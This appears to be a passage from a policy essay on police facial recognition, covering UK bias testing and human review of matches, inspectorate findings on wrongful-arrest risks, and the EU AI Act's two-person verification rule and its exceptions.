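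The Home Office had already bought a new program, which it planned to try out in early 2026, when it published the test, so publicity cannot have been the only reason for the purchase. It says police can use the new program at settings with "no significant demographic variation". That is a weaker claim than a finding of no bias. In the test of the old program, the difference between the 1.2% rate for Black women at 0.85 and the zero rate for white women was not statistically significant either. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences are not significant, so a biased system could pass more easily in a test with fewer volunteers.

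Local scrutiny has sometimes led to quicker action. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passing crowds, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks.

### Two officers looking at the same face

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A specially trained operator looks at the candidates the program returns and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who looks again and considers the other evidence. The laboratory's test did not cover these checks, so its false-match rates are not rates of wrongful arrest.

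As with Meta's cross-check, a second reviewer who relies on the first adds less protection. If the operator and the investigator each wrongly accept one false match in five, one in 25 gets past both when they work independently. If the investigator instead accepts four fifths of the operator's mistakes, about one in six does. The check doesn't remove the gap between groups in either case. If reviewers let through the same share of false matches for Black and white women, Black women still face about 100 times the risk that white women do at a threshold of 0.80. The reviewers' task is also hard because the program has picked out the most similar faces from millions.

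In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how these checks work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. Inspectors also found that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

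The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. The share was 14% under the higher threshold in 2024. The increase may reflect better photographs from police, but it does not suggest that the higher threshold had been restored.

Wilding and Boffey note that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak reassurance, because the inspectors found that police did not always record their use of the program. Someone could become a suspect because of a false match without any record of it.

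American cases show what can happen when the checks fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a white grandmother in Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match. It says most known victims of such errors have not been white. Outside policing, federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. They found more false positives in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

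The British government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings.

### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a second human check but allows an exception for some of the most serious uses. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

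The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot exempt itself, because a law has to provide for the exception. The Act does not define "disproportionate", so a country could require two reviewers while its neighbour requires one.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal included the two-person rule without this exception, which member states added in their 2022 negotiating position. The Act's preamble justifies it only by the "specificities" of these areas. The practical argument for it is that a small police unit or border post may not have two trained people available at night, and a delay could let a dangerous suspect escape or keep travellers waiting. This argument is strongest in emergencies and weaker for searches of old security footage, where an investigator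 usually has time to ask a colleague.

The rule is also less demanding than it may sound. The preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough. A hurried colleague could therefore satisfy the rule with a click, and experience at the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows that even expert review can correct few errors. British police already use two reviewers, but inspectors still found officers who relied too heavily on the program.

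Police are still subject to some human oversight where the exception applies. When they use such a system on recorded images in a criminal investigation, Article 26 forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. They also need authorisation from a court or similar authority for most of these searches, though not for the first identification of a suspect.

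Outsiders will find it hard to see how authorities use the exception. The Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but Article 49(4) puts the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read. These entries also leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic, and the summary of the user's assessment of how the system could affect people's rights.

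Governments said this secrecy protected sensitive operational information. A suspect who knew which system the police used, and where, might avoid it more easily. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an investigation, but a weaker one for hiding a system's name or a summary of its risks. The British government published the laboratory's false-match rates by ethnic group while keeping the police threshold secret.

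Critics object that the Act gives the least protection to people who most need it. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of digital rights and migrants' groups argued in 2024 that the Act created separate, weaker rules for police and migration authorities. Migrants often have little access to lawyers, and some already face extra scrutiny because of their nationality, as the British visa system shows. If they don't know a system exists, they cannot easily challenge its mistakes. The secret section also makes an audit like *Gender Shades* harder, because researchers cannot name a product if they don't know an agency is using it.

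The rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 14(5), do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duty to register depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it should start on that date too. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, and AI components of the EU's large border and asylum databases may have until the end of 2030.
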